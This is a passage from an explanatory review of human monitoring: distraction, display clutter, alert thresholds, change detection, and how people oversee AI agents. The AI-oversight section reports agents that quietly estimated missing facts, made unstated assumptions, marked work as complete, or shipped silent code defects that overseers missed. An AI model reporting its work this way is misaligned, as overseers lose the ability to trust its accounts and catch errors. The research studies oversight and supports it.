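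In a classic study, Forster and Lavie found that fully irrelevant distractors did not slow people in a demanding search. Manini, Garre-Frutos and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction Under High Perceptual Load*, report that the distractors made people respond significantly faster in such a search. If people had not processed the distractors, their speed should not have changed. Manini and colleagues then combined the results of other studies that had used Forster and Lavie's task and found the same effect.

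The faster responses came with more errors. *Facilitation by Irrelevant Distractors Under High Perceptual Load* describes a reanalysis of open data in which distractors near the target accounted for most of the gain in speed, while those far from it were associated with more errors. The proposed explanation is that the distractor acts as a general alerting signal, and that people quickly stop their attention from moving all the way to it because the target is never there. The effect of distance supports this explanation, but it comes from a reanalysis, not an experiment designed to test the idea. People may also have responded faster because they answered on less evidence.

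In either case, researchers who record only speed can conclude that a distractor is harmless when it isn't. Suppose people take 800 ms and answer 90% of trials correctly without a distractor, and take 790 ms and answer 88% correctly with one. They look 10 ms faster with the distractor, but after Snowden and Gray's correction they are 9 ms slower (898 against 889). For most monitoring tasks, the lost accuracy would matter more than a difference of 9 or 10 ms.

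### The cost of being ready for a distractor

Distractors can also slow people on trials where none appears. Dissegna, Chelazzi and Turatto, in *Ignoring distractors takes its (memory) toll*, measured this in four online experiments with 320 people. Participants judged whether a small striped patch leaned two degrees to the left or to the right. They first did 100 trials without distractors. In the next 100, some trials had a distractor over the patch, which was a faint picture of an animal or a fruit, or a scrambled version of the picture.

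In the second half of the first experiment, distractors appeared on 20% of trials for one group and 80% for the other. Trials without a distractor were identical in both halves, but people were slower on them in the second half, by 13 ms in the 20% group and 56 ms in the 80% group, even though practice should have made them faster. The researchers found that caution after an error or a distractor could not explain the difference between the groups. They attribute the slowing, which they call a filtering cost, to people staying ready to reject a distractor.

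The readiness did help people ignore distractors. When one appeared, it slowed responses by a further 69 ms in the 80% group, compared with 204 ms in the 20% group. But frequent distractors still slowed people more overall. Averaged over all trials, responses in the second half were about 112 ms slower than in the first half for the 80% group, and about 54 ms slower for the 20% group.

The strength of the distractors affected the filtering cost less than expected. In the second experiment, whole pictures interfered with the judgment far more than scrambled ones (104 ms against 58 ms), but the filtering cost was nearly the same, at 32 ms for whole pictures and 36 ms for scrambled ones. The third experiment kept distractors on 80% of trials but varied the number of different pictures. The filtering cost was 17 ms with one picture, 50 ms with two, 49 ms with four and 13 ms with eight.

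Dissegna and colleagues suggest that people keep a template of each picture in working memory so that they can reject it quickly. Working memory holds about four items, so with eight pictures people may stop using separate templates and filter in some less demanding way. The researchers had not predicted the drop in the filtering delay, and they do not know why people wouldn't use the less demanding way from the start. They tested the idea in the fourth experiment by showing the same eight pictures one after another in short runs, so that people needed only one or two templates at a time. The delay rose to 36 ms. However, they compared this with the eight-picture group from the earlier experiment, and the difference was not large relative to the variation between people, so the evidence for the memory explanation is weaker than the evidence for the filtering delay itself.

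An operator may therefore seem used to a few familiar distractions and still perform worse because of them. The experiments used pictures placed directly over the target, and a television at the edge of the room may be much easier to ignore. Still, removing a frequent distractor should help even an operator who no longer seems to notice it.

### Pictures and conversation during a long watch

The experiments so far used fast-paced tasks that lasted a few minutes. During a long watch, the operator also has to cope with the vigilance decrement, and an irrelevant stimulus might relieve some of the monotony while taking attention from the task.

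Helton and Russell (2011) showed people irrelevant pictures during a vigilance task. People who saw unpleasant, arousing pictures missed significantly more targets than those who saw neutral pictures or none. Unpleasant material may occupy working memory after the picture has gone, leaving less of it for the task. If so, the content of an interruption matters as well as its frequency. A distressing message from home could harm performance more than an advertisement that takes just as long to read.

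Flood, Näswall and Helton (2015), in *The effects of emotional stimuli on visuo-spatial vigilance*, found a possible benefit of arousing pictures. They divided 95 people into four groups, which saw positive or negative pictures that were either arousing or calmer. They measured performance before the pictures, when they first appeared and afterwards. Performance declined less in the groups that saw arousing pictures, and how arousing the pictures were mattered more than whether they were positive or negative. In the groups that saw arousing pictures, how energetic people felt at the end predicted how much their performance had declined.

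The two results are compatible. Flood and colleagues suggest that an arousing picture may disrupt the task while it is on the screen but improve performance later by making people more alert. However, they compared arousing pictures with non-arousing ones, so their result does not establish that people who saw arousing pictures did better than they would have with no pictures. Helton and Russell's result suggests that they may do worse at first.

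The net effect of the stimulation would then depend on how often it comes. For example, an operator might catch 70% of events late in a dull watch. An arousing picture might cut this to 50% for five seconds, then raise it to 80% for the next several minutes. One picture every five minutes would clearly improve detection overall. With one every 15 seconds, the operator would spend a third of the time at 50% and the rest at 80%, which averages 70%, the same as with no pictures. More frequent pictures would lower detection.

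Conversation probably involves the same trade-off. The telephone message that helped Mackworth's observers was brief and came when detection had already fallen. A long conversation, by contrast, requires the operator to follow what is said and plan replies, which loads working memory. Load theory's second mechanism predicts that other distractors then become harder to ignore. Varied lighting could also make a monotonous watch less dull, with the advantage that the operator doesn't need to interpret or answer it. A lighting change that made the display harder to read, or that looked like a signal, would lose that advantage.

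Stimulation of this kind should help most when the operator is drowsy or bored, the events they are watching for last long enough to be noticed after a short interruption, and the interruption ends by itself. An operator who is already busy gains little alertness from it and has more events to miss. Load theory alone implies roughly the opposite, that irrelevant stimuli do the most damage when the screen is quiet. Both can be true, because a distractor can take the operator's attention for a few seconds and still leave them more alert for the next few minutes.

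### From milliseconds to missed events

A delay of 56 ms is too small to matter in most monitoring tasks. At 100 kilometers an hour, a car covers about 1.6 meters in that time. Waymo's remote agents have seconds to answer, and 56 ms is about a third of their one-way connection delay. Even the 204 ms delay that a rare distractor caused in the experiments with striped patches would add less than six meters to the car's stopping distance. That extra distance could determine whether an emergency stop ends in a collision, but the same delay would make no difference to a technician who has ten minutes to close a valve.

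The errors are more worrying. In Snowden and Gray's second experiment, when the display lasted 200 ms, a neutral letter barely changed the error rate. At low load, though, people made errors on 4% of trials when the distractor matched the target and on 20% when it was the other possible target. Operators face a similar conflict when something irrelevant resembles the sign they are looking for or the sign that all is well. A green light on a neighboring machine could be more dangerous than a cartoon, because it could lead the operator to judge that their own machine is fine.

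Laboratory tasks also leave out what may be the most harmful effect of distraction, looking away from the task. Experimenters either tell people to keep their eyes on the center of the screen or show the display too briefly for them to look elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, an operator who notices a message can turn to it and read it. Suppose a message arrives once a minute, the operator looks at it for five seconds, and each event to be detected is visible for two seconds. An event that begins in the first three seconds of the glance will be over before the operator looks back. The operator therefore misses three seconds' worth of events in every 60, or 5%, even if they correctly judge every event they see. If the events last longer than five seconds, the operator can catch all of them, though sometimes a little late.

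Such glances are lapses and can have serious consequences. *Irrelevant sights and sounds require spatial suppression* cites a finding that distraction by irrelevant stimuli accounted for more than 10% of crashes that put the driver in hospital. The millisecond differences are useful mainly as a sensitive test of whether a stimulus attracts attention at all. They do not indicate how long an operator will keep looking at the stimulus, which depends on what it is and whether anything prompts the operator to look back at the task.

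Snowden and Gray conclude that load theory is not ready for use in applied settings, and it would be unwise to fill a quiet screen with extra work to try to shut out distractors. Separating the relevant area from everything else has better support. Snowden and Gray describe an experiment by Biggs and Gibson in which a circle drawn around the target area reduced the effect of a distractor outside it, at both low and high load. Such a border gives the operator nothing extra to search through, and it would work whether or not load theory is correct.

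## Cluttered displays and surplus information from AI systems

The circle in Biggs and Gibson's experiment could safely separate the target area from everything else because nothing outside it mattered. Few working displays can be divided this cleanly. Every gauge on a control panel is there for a reason, but at any given moment most of them are irrelevant to the operator's question. Clutter is material that lengthens the search for what matters, and unlike a cartoon or a ringing phone, it is often part of the job.

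### Amount and organization

*The Effects of Data Density, Display Organization, and Stress on Search Performance* (Moacdieh and Sarter, 2017) separates the number of items on a display from how well they are organized. Researchers often equate clutter with the number of items. Twenty engineering students searched for an icon in a mock graphics program that displayed either 119 icons or about 40. The icons were either in boxed and labeled groups, such as tools for writing or for aligning, or scattered at random. The students had learned which group each target belonged to. The target could appear more than once, so they had to search the whole display.

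People responded more slowly and less accurately when there were more icons and when the icons were badly organized. Adding icons also slowed people more when the icons were scattered, perhaps because grouping limits how many items a person has to check. By a rough count, if 42 icons form seven labeled groups of six, someone who reads the labels first checks at most 13 items (seven labels and six icons). With 120 icons in 20 groups, the maximum rises to 26. If the icons are scattered, it rises from 42 to 120.

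Moacdieh and Sarter also put the students under time pressure, with an audible count of the seconds and prizes of up to $75. The students answered faster and did no worse. This is only partly reassuring, because a contest for $75 is much less stressful than an emergency.

Cockpit studies have used more realistic tasks but often very few participants. In *Measurement and Modeling of Display Clutter in Advanced Flight Deck Technologies* (Stelzer, Kaber and colleagues, 2012), six commercial pilots flew simulated approaches with displays at three levels of clutter while the researchers varied the pilots' workload. A sample of six can help researchers develop a way to rate clutter, but it is too small to estimate precisely how much clutter impairs flying.

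### Calculating clutter from a screenshot

In 2007 Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano published feature congestion, a measure of clutter that a computer can calculate from an image, so designers can assess a display before anyone uses it. *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?* (2025) explains that the measure is based on the idea that the more cluttered a display is, the harder it is to add a new item that reliably draws attention. The measure therefore depends on how much neighboring parts of the image differ. Scrutinizer, a tool that calculates it, notes that a page full of evenly spaced items of the same size and color is not cluttered in this sense.

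Lightness alone is enough to show how this works. Suppose half the points in one patch of a screen have a lightness of 45 and half have 55, on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean μ is 50 and the standard deviation σ is 5. In a second patch, half the points are at 20 and half at 80, so the mean is again 50 but the standard deviation is 30. A designer now adds a warning icon with a lightness x of 95 to each patch. Its distance from the surroundings, in standard deviations, is:

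distance = |x − μ| / σ

That gives 45/5 = 9 in the first patch, where the icon is conspicuous, and 45/30 = 1.5 in the second, where the same icon is easy to miss.

For the full measure, the program calculates the local variation in color, contrast and orientation at several scales, from fine detail to broad areas, and keeps the largest value for each feature at each point. It then adds the three resulting maps with fixed weights to produce a map of where the display is most congested. The overall score is the average over this map.

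The feature congestion score is a poor guide to how complex a display looks to people. In *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), it had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how complex visualizations were (r = 0.007). One image scored 320 while all the others scored between 1 and 10, and leaving it out raised the correlation to 0.21. Even then, the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the ratings. Complexity ratings and search times measure different things, though, so the score could still be useful for predicting whether people will find things.

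General clutter measures also ignore how vision varies across the visual field, according to *Can Peripheral Representations Improve Clutter Metrics on Complex Scenes?* (2016), which adds a model of peripheral vision. According to *Visual clutter* (Semizer, Gopu and Weiss, 2026), most mathematical models capture different aspects of clutter, so two of them may disagree about the same screen.

Feature congestion also doesn't measure meaning. If a designer shuffled the icons in Moacdieh and Sarter's grouped display but left the boxes and labels in place, the score would probably barely change, because the colors and edges would be much the same. But the labels would be wrong, so people would take much longer to find anything.

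### The cost of removing a reading

Moacdieh and Sarter's results seem to support removing items from a display to shorten searches. But the target was on the screen in every trial they analyzed, so their experiment could not measure what happens when a designer has removed the item the operator needs.

Whether an item on a display is clutter depends on the task. A pump's bearing temperature may be useless to an operator who is adjusting the flow, but essential when the pump begins to fail. Average search time is a bad basis for decisions about readings that matter only in rare faults. Suppose that moving the temperature to a second screen saves one second on each of 1,000 routine checks, but the operator takes 30 seconds to find it in the one fault where they need it. The change saves time on average, but if the pump seizes 20 seconds after the first sign of trouble, the operator finds the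 reading too late.

The display could bring the reading back automatically when the system detects a fault, but operators need the raw readings most when the system fails to detect one. Organizing the display well is often safer than removing readings, because a reading in a familiar, labeled place is easy to ignore and is still there when someone needs it. Moacdieh and Sarter note that a display may be cluttered for a novice but not for an experienced user, who presumably knows which parts to skip.

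### What AI systems show their overseers

People who oversee AI systems face a similar choice, mostly with text instead of gauges. An AI agent's interface may show the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software), screenshots, a summary and a confidence score. A trace is the record of what an agent did and why.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that transparency, explanations and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants also wanted more insight into how the system reached its decisions. But they had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each, and many found checking every test frustrating and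 ineffective. Explanations would have given them more to read in that time.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. This is a position paper that draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. The claim is plausible if reviewing means reading everything. It does not address whether people catch more or fewer errors when they see more of the material, but several recent experiments have measured this.

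*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could inspect a long trace of each. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. That assumption looks as routine as most of the trace, so a reader who doesn't know that residents pay a different price has little reason to question it.

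The second study tested shorter summaries. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and a list of the agent's assumptions. The checklist design also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

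The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that combined the trace, the checklist and highlighted evidence. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is only two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole gain. With the new interface, they took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error, down from 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. All these differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants.

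### Explanations and missed errors

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested different kinds of explanation for AI answers on people who could not easily check the answers. They recruited high school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Each person judged eight AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The table converts the results into signal detection terms, with a wrong answer as the problem to detect.

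| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning text | 46% | 25% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures support a milder conclusion than the one they draw. They conclude that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But reasoning text left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged at 54% and improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) as much as the two-sided explanation did. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by only four percentage points. The two-sided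 explanation had the best hit rate, but its seven-point lead over no explanation is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

The first column matters most for someone whose job is to catch errors, and reasoning text did not improve the results there. Both reasoning text and the improved interface in the browser-agent study made people less likely to reject good work, but no more likely to catch bad work. That saves time and effort, but an organization that adds explanations to catch more errors may not catch any more than before.

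People's own impressions would not reveal this. Participants who found the full reasoning text helpful accepted 87% of the answers they saw and were right 56% of the time, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. In a related result, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who missed an error planted in the reasoning trusted the model almost as much as people who had read reasoning without errors.

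Some kinds of information seem to help people rely less on wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased reliance on correct ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Both give the reader something to check the answer against, whereas a fluent explanation mostly repeats it at greater length. The evidence for confidence figures is weaker. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which these figures brought people's trust to the right level but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people still could not tell which of the equally confident answers were wrong.

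A clear sign of failure may help people more than any amount of detail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Its code was either correct, visibly failing, or defective in a way that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were still confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it. More text would not obviously have helped them, since they already had the code and could test it.

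None of these experiments varied the volume of material over hours of work, so they do not directly test the claim by Mitchell and colleagues. They do suggest that having overseers read more is unlikely to help much. Reading a random sample is no better when a single step matters. If an agent takes 200 steps and the overseer inspects 20 at random, the chance of seeing the only bad step is 10%. Someone or something has to choose what the overseer looks at. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for automated monitors meant to do this by finding consequential choices that an agent did not bring to the user's attention and locating the evidence for them.

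### Highlighting what matters

Highlighting can shorten a search by making some data stand out, without removing any readings from the display. But highlights become less effective as they multiply, because they make the display more varied and a new item then stands out less. Feature congestion measures this effect. One orange icon among 31 gray ones is easy to find, but if 15 are orange, another orange icon hardly stands out.

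Highlights can also mislead people when the process that chooses them is faulty. In the browser-agent study, the researchers made the highlights and check marks by hand from the agent's account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as completed, the participant saw a green check mark next to it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these check marks may have contributed to participants' misplaced confidence.

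A fixed rule, such as highlighting every critical reading for five seconds, doesn't account for what the operator already knows. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a program that does. Their simulated operator watches four delivery drones with eight readings each, such as battery level and whether the rotors work. For each of the 32 readings, the program tracks the actual value and the value the operator believes, which is the one the operator last saw.

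At each step, the drones' readings change and the program decides which icons to highlight. A model of visual attention then gives the probability that the operator will look at each icon next, with higher probabilities for highlighted ones. The simulation draws one icon at random according to these probabilities and updates the operator's belief about that reading. All the other beliefs stay as they were and gradually go out of date. The program then receives a score:

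R = −Σ w |actual value − believed value| − H × (number of highlights)

The sum runs over all 32 readings, and w is the importance of each one. Rotor function has a weight of 100 and distance to the destination a weight of 1. H is the penalty for each highlight, which the researchers set at 500. The program learns by trial and error, over many simulated steps, to choose highlights that lead to the best long-run scores.

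With these penalties, the program uses highlights sparingly. If a rotor stops (its value changes from 1 to 0) and the operator has not noticed, the penalty is 100 points per step. The penalty for highlighting the icon, H, is 500 points per step. Ignoring any other effects, highlighting for one step is worthwhile only if it gets the operator to look more than five steps sooner. A lower H would produce more highlights, but the method itself does not determine which value is right for real people.

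In one simulated episode, a drone met dangerous winds just as a failed rotor recovered. The program highlighted the rotor. After the simulated operator happened to look at the wind speed and then the rotor, the program removed the highlight and added none for the wind, although the wind was still dangerous. This makes sense in the simulation, where looking at an icon always corrects the operator's belief about it. Real operators can look at a reading without taking it in, or soon forget it, so they might still need the highlight.

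Klößner and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They judged the program's behavior by inspecting examples from the simulation, and in some examples the program failed to highlight something it probably should have. They had not yet tested whether it helps real users.

### Watching the warnings instead of the robots

Highlighting can also change where people look the rest of the time. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), people monitored simulated robots that followed planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to veer off its path. Unless the participant redirected it, after six seconds it either corrected itself or stopped. Participants monitored three or six robots, with or without orange warning icons in a list beside the map. Each of the four combinations lasted two and a half minutes, and the analysis included 21 people.

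The warnings helped. With six robots, the median number of complete stops was two without warnings and zero with them, and participants redirected straying robots about two seconds sooner when they had warnings. With three robots, they did so about one second sooner. Participants also found it less exhausting to pick out the important information with warnings.

But more than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back, not to monitor them. One said it was much easier "to just watch for the warning signs". Bahodi and colleagues describe this as fixation on the alerts and report that participants lost their overview of the other robots. This evidence comes from interviews, and the researchers did not track eye movements. Six people said they still preferred the map.

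Watching only the list was a sensible strategy in this experiment, because the icons covered the only kind of problem the robots could have. On a real farm, a robot might follow its planned path into a flooded field while its icon in the list stayed normal. Only someone looking at the map or a camera could notice. The experiment included no such events, so it could not measure how often people would miss them.

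Even a large loss of this kind could be worth accepting. Suppose operators without warnings catch 80% of problems. With warnings, they catch every problem that triggers a warning but only 20% of the rest. If warnings cover 95% of problems, operators catch 96% overall. That is a large improvement, unless the remaining 5% are the most serious, in which case the warnings could do more harm than good. A fair test of a warning system should therefore include problems that it does not detect.

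Where the warnings appear may also matter. Five participants suggested putting them on the map, so that people would not have to look back and forth between the map and the list. An operator who responded to a warning on the map would already be looking at the robots, and might notice other problems.

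## Where to set the threshold for an alert

A warning system on a real farm would rely on imperfect position readings, so it would sometimes be wrong about which robots were straying. Its designer has to choose an alert threshold, and a more lenient one means fewer misses but more false alarms. If problems are rare, most alerts can be false even when the detector is very good.

### Rare problems and predictive value

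Suppose a machine checks 10,000 events, of which 10 are real problems. It has a hit rate (H) of 95% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 5%, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 3.29. On average, it issues alerts for 9.5 of the 10 problems and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless events. The operator receives about 509 alerts, and only 1.9% of them point to a real problem. This percentage is the predictive value of an alert.

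The general formula uses the base rate p, the share of all events that are real problems. A share pH of all events are problems that trigger an alert, and a share (1 − p)F are harmless events that trigger one. Dividing the first by the total gives:

predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

In the example, p is 0.001, so there are 999 harmless events for every problem. Even a small false-alarm rate F then produces far more false alarms than hits.

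Swets, Dawes and Monahan give an extreme case in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000). The US Federal Aviation Administration considered a luggage detector that would catch 95% of plastic explosives but also raise an alarm for 5% of bags without them. It would have produced an estimated 5 million false alarms for every real detection, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* likewise explains that car collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the sensors are good.

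A detector's predictive value also changes when people use it where the condition is more or less common. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests that used the same thresholds for blood donors, with about 30 infections per 100,000 people, and for visitors to methadone clinics, with about 45,000 per 100,000. One of these tests had a hit rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. By the formula, a positive result would be right about 0.5% of the time among the donors and 94% of the time among the clinic visitors.

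### The cost of each error

A threshold can be right even if its alerts have a low predictive value, because a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. To find the best threshold, assume that only misses and false alarms do harm. The likelihood ratio L is the probability of the evidence if the event is a real problem, divided by its probability if the event is harmless. If p is the probability of a real problem before considering the evidence, the odds of a real problem after considering it are L × p/(1 − p).

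If the machine stays silent, it risks a miss. If it issues an alert, it risks a false alarm. The alert is worthwhile when:

L × p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Rearranging this gives the likelihood ratio at which the machine should start to issue alerts:

best threshold = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In 1954, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. Swets and colleagues recommend this version for medical and safety decisions.

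In the example, (1 − p)/p is 999. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The two bell curves cross there, and the detector has its original rates of 95% and 5%. The table shows the best thresholds for this ratio of harm and two lower ones, with the same detector and 10,000 events.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | H | F | Alerts | Problems caught | Predictive value |
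|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 509 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 83% | 0.95% | 103 | 8.3 | 8% |
| About 9 | 58% | 0.1% | 16 | 5.8 | 37% |

If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the lenient threshold in the first row is better than the strict one in the last row. The strict threshold's 4.2 misses and 10 false alarms are together as bad as about 4,200 false alarms. The lenient threshold's errors are as bad as about 1,000, and half of that total comes from actual false alarms. The strict threshold looks much better to someone who sees only the alerts, because more than a third of them are real. Designers tend to choose low thresholds as a fail-safe measure, according to *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014).

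### When operators leave alerts unanswered

These figures apply only if operators answer every alert. Suppose they skip some, and the skipped alerts are no more likely to be false than the rest. At the lenient threshold, operators who answer half of the alerts catch 4.75 problems, fewer than the 5.8 they would catch by answering every alert at the strict threshold. The lenient threshold catches fewer problems than the strict one whenever operators answer less than about 61% (5.8/9.5) of the lenient alerts.

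The break-even point is slightly higher, at about 64%, if the comparison also counts the burden of answering false alarms (with a miss still treated as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms). People could answer every alert at both settings, or neglect some at the strict setting too. But they have much more reason to stop answering when 9.5 of 509 alerts are real than when 5.8 of 16 are. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials had asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The machine in the example would reach that proportion at a hit rate of about 88% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%.

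Some alarm systems avoid part of this problem by showing how strong the evidence is for each alert. Of the 509 alerts at the lenient threshold, 16 would also pass the strict one. The machine could mark those 16 as urgent and the other 493 as cautions, of which 0.75% are real. Operators who answered all the urgent alerts and half of the cautions would answer 262 alerts and catch about 7.6 problems, compared with about 4.9 if they answered 262 unmarked alerts at random.

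### Waiting for more evidence

In the example so far, the machine classifies each event once. A temperature sensor on a pump instead produces a stream of readings, so the machine can wait for more evidence before it issues an alert. Waiting reduces false alarms but delays the alert. Jones describes the same trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, because of a sensor error or because the hazard goes away by itself.

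The mathematics of this trade-off comes from factory quality control. Walter Shewhart proposed plotting measurements on a chart and raising an alarm the first time one fell outside fixed limits. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*, his method ignores earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page later proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements. His cumulative-sum detector updates a running total S with each new reading:

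S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log likelihood ratio)

The machine issues an alert when S reaches a threshold h. Readings more typical of a problem than of normal operation have a positive log likelihood ratio and raise S, while normal-looking readings lower it. S cannot fall below zero. Without that limit, S would become very negative during a long normal period, and the evidence of a new fault would have to cancel that negative total before the machine could issue an alert.

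Suppose the pump's normal readings average 0 and a fault raises the average to 1, measured in standard deviations of the readings. The log likelihood ratio of a reading x is then x − 0.5. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, also gives half the size of the shift, here 0.5, as the best amount to subtract from each reading. The table shows six readings.

| Reading | Evidence added | Running total |
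|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

With h at 2.5, the machine issues an alert at the sixth reading. No reading is higher than 2.0, and a reading of 2.0 is unusual but would occur by chance fairly often in a long stream. The alert comes from several fairly high readings close together.

### The price of fewer false alarms

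A higher threshold h makes false alarms rarer, because a chance run of high readings has to be longer or more extreme to reach it. The average time between false alarms grows roughly as e^h. The delay in detecting a real fault grows much more slowly, roughly as h/D, where D is the average evidence each reading adds once the fault has begun. For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5.

To make false alarms ten times rarer, the designer must raise the threshold h by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The extra delay is 2.3/0.5, or about 4.6 readings. That is about five seconds if the sensor reports every second, but more than four days if a technician takes one reading a day. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how long the operator needs to act.

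Using past readings as well as the current one can greatly shorten the delay before an alert. Suppose a Shewhart chart, which judges each reading alone, raises a false alarm on one normal reading in 1,000. After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading has only about a 1.8% chance of crossing the chart's limit, so the average delay is about 55 readings. A cumulative-sum detector with its threshold h set at 6.9 takes about 14 readings and raises false alarms no more often.

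No method does better than Page's on the usual measure of delay, which Gary Lorden defined in 1971. It is the average delay in the worst case, across all possible times of the change and all possible earlier readings. Lorden showed that Page's method is optimal in the limit as false alarms become very rare. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, George Moustakides then proved that it is exactly optimal by the same measure.

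These proofs assume that readings are independent and that the size of the change is known. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out that real readings often depend on one another, and that a system may go through several phases after a fault. The alert may also take a very long time if the change is much smaller than expected. If the designer expects a shift of one standard deviation but the fault causes a shift of only 0.4 standard deviations, each reading adds −0.1 on average, so the total tends to fall even though the pump is faulty.

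Delays also vary a lot from one run to the next. Xie and colleagues show a simulated run in which the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. A cumulative-sum detector with its threshold h at 2 finds the change 60 readings later. Setting h at 1 would speed up detection of a real change, but in this run it causes a false alarm at reading 112. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's example, a related method takes about 500 readings to detect a change of the same size. The methods and thresholds differ, so the two runs do not show which method is better, but a designer should not rely on one successful test to predict the delay.

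### Better evidence

Moving the threshold only trades missed events against false alarms. Reducing one without increasing the other requires better evidence or a better way of using it.

In an illustrative mammography example from Swets and colleagues, radiologists who call for further tests when the probability of cancer is above 5% catch 80% of cancers and flag 20% of women without cancer. With a threshold of 2%, they catch 95% but flag 50%. Sensitivity (d′), which here measures how well they distinguish women with cancer from women without it, is almost the same at both thresholds, at 1.68 and 1.64.

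Swets and colleagues also describe an experiment in which general radiologists rated a checklist of visual features in each image, and a statistical rule combined the ratings into a probability of cancer. The checklist and rule raised the radiologists' hit rate from 67% to 80% at a false-alarm rate of 20%. The radiologists could instead have kept their hit rate at 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. The checklist and rule made both improvements possible, and the threshold determines which one the radiologists get.

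Taking a second reading can have an even larger effect. In the example with 10,000 events, suppose the machine combines two independent readings of each event. Its sensitivity rises by a factor of √2, from 3.29 to 4.65, so it can catch the same 95% of problems with about 13 false alarms instead of 500. The predictive value rises from 1.9% to 42%. The readings have to be independent, though. Dirt on a lens, for example, will probably cause the same error in both images.

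Better evidence also shortens the delay of a cumulative-sum detector. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) treats D as a kind of distance between normal and changed readings, and the delay shrinks as D grows. For a shift in the average, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. Halving the sensor's noise doubles the shift on this scale and quadruples D. Reducing false alarms tenfold then adds about 1.2 readings to the delay instead of 4.6. For the small shift in Xie and colleagues' simulation, it would add about 460.

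### The operator as a second detector

In most monitoring tasks, an operator checks each alert before anyone acts on it, so the machine and the person form two detectors in series. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the machine alone. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) found that this threshold is not the best one for the person and machine together.

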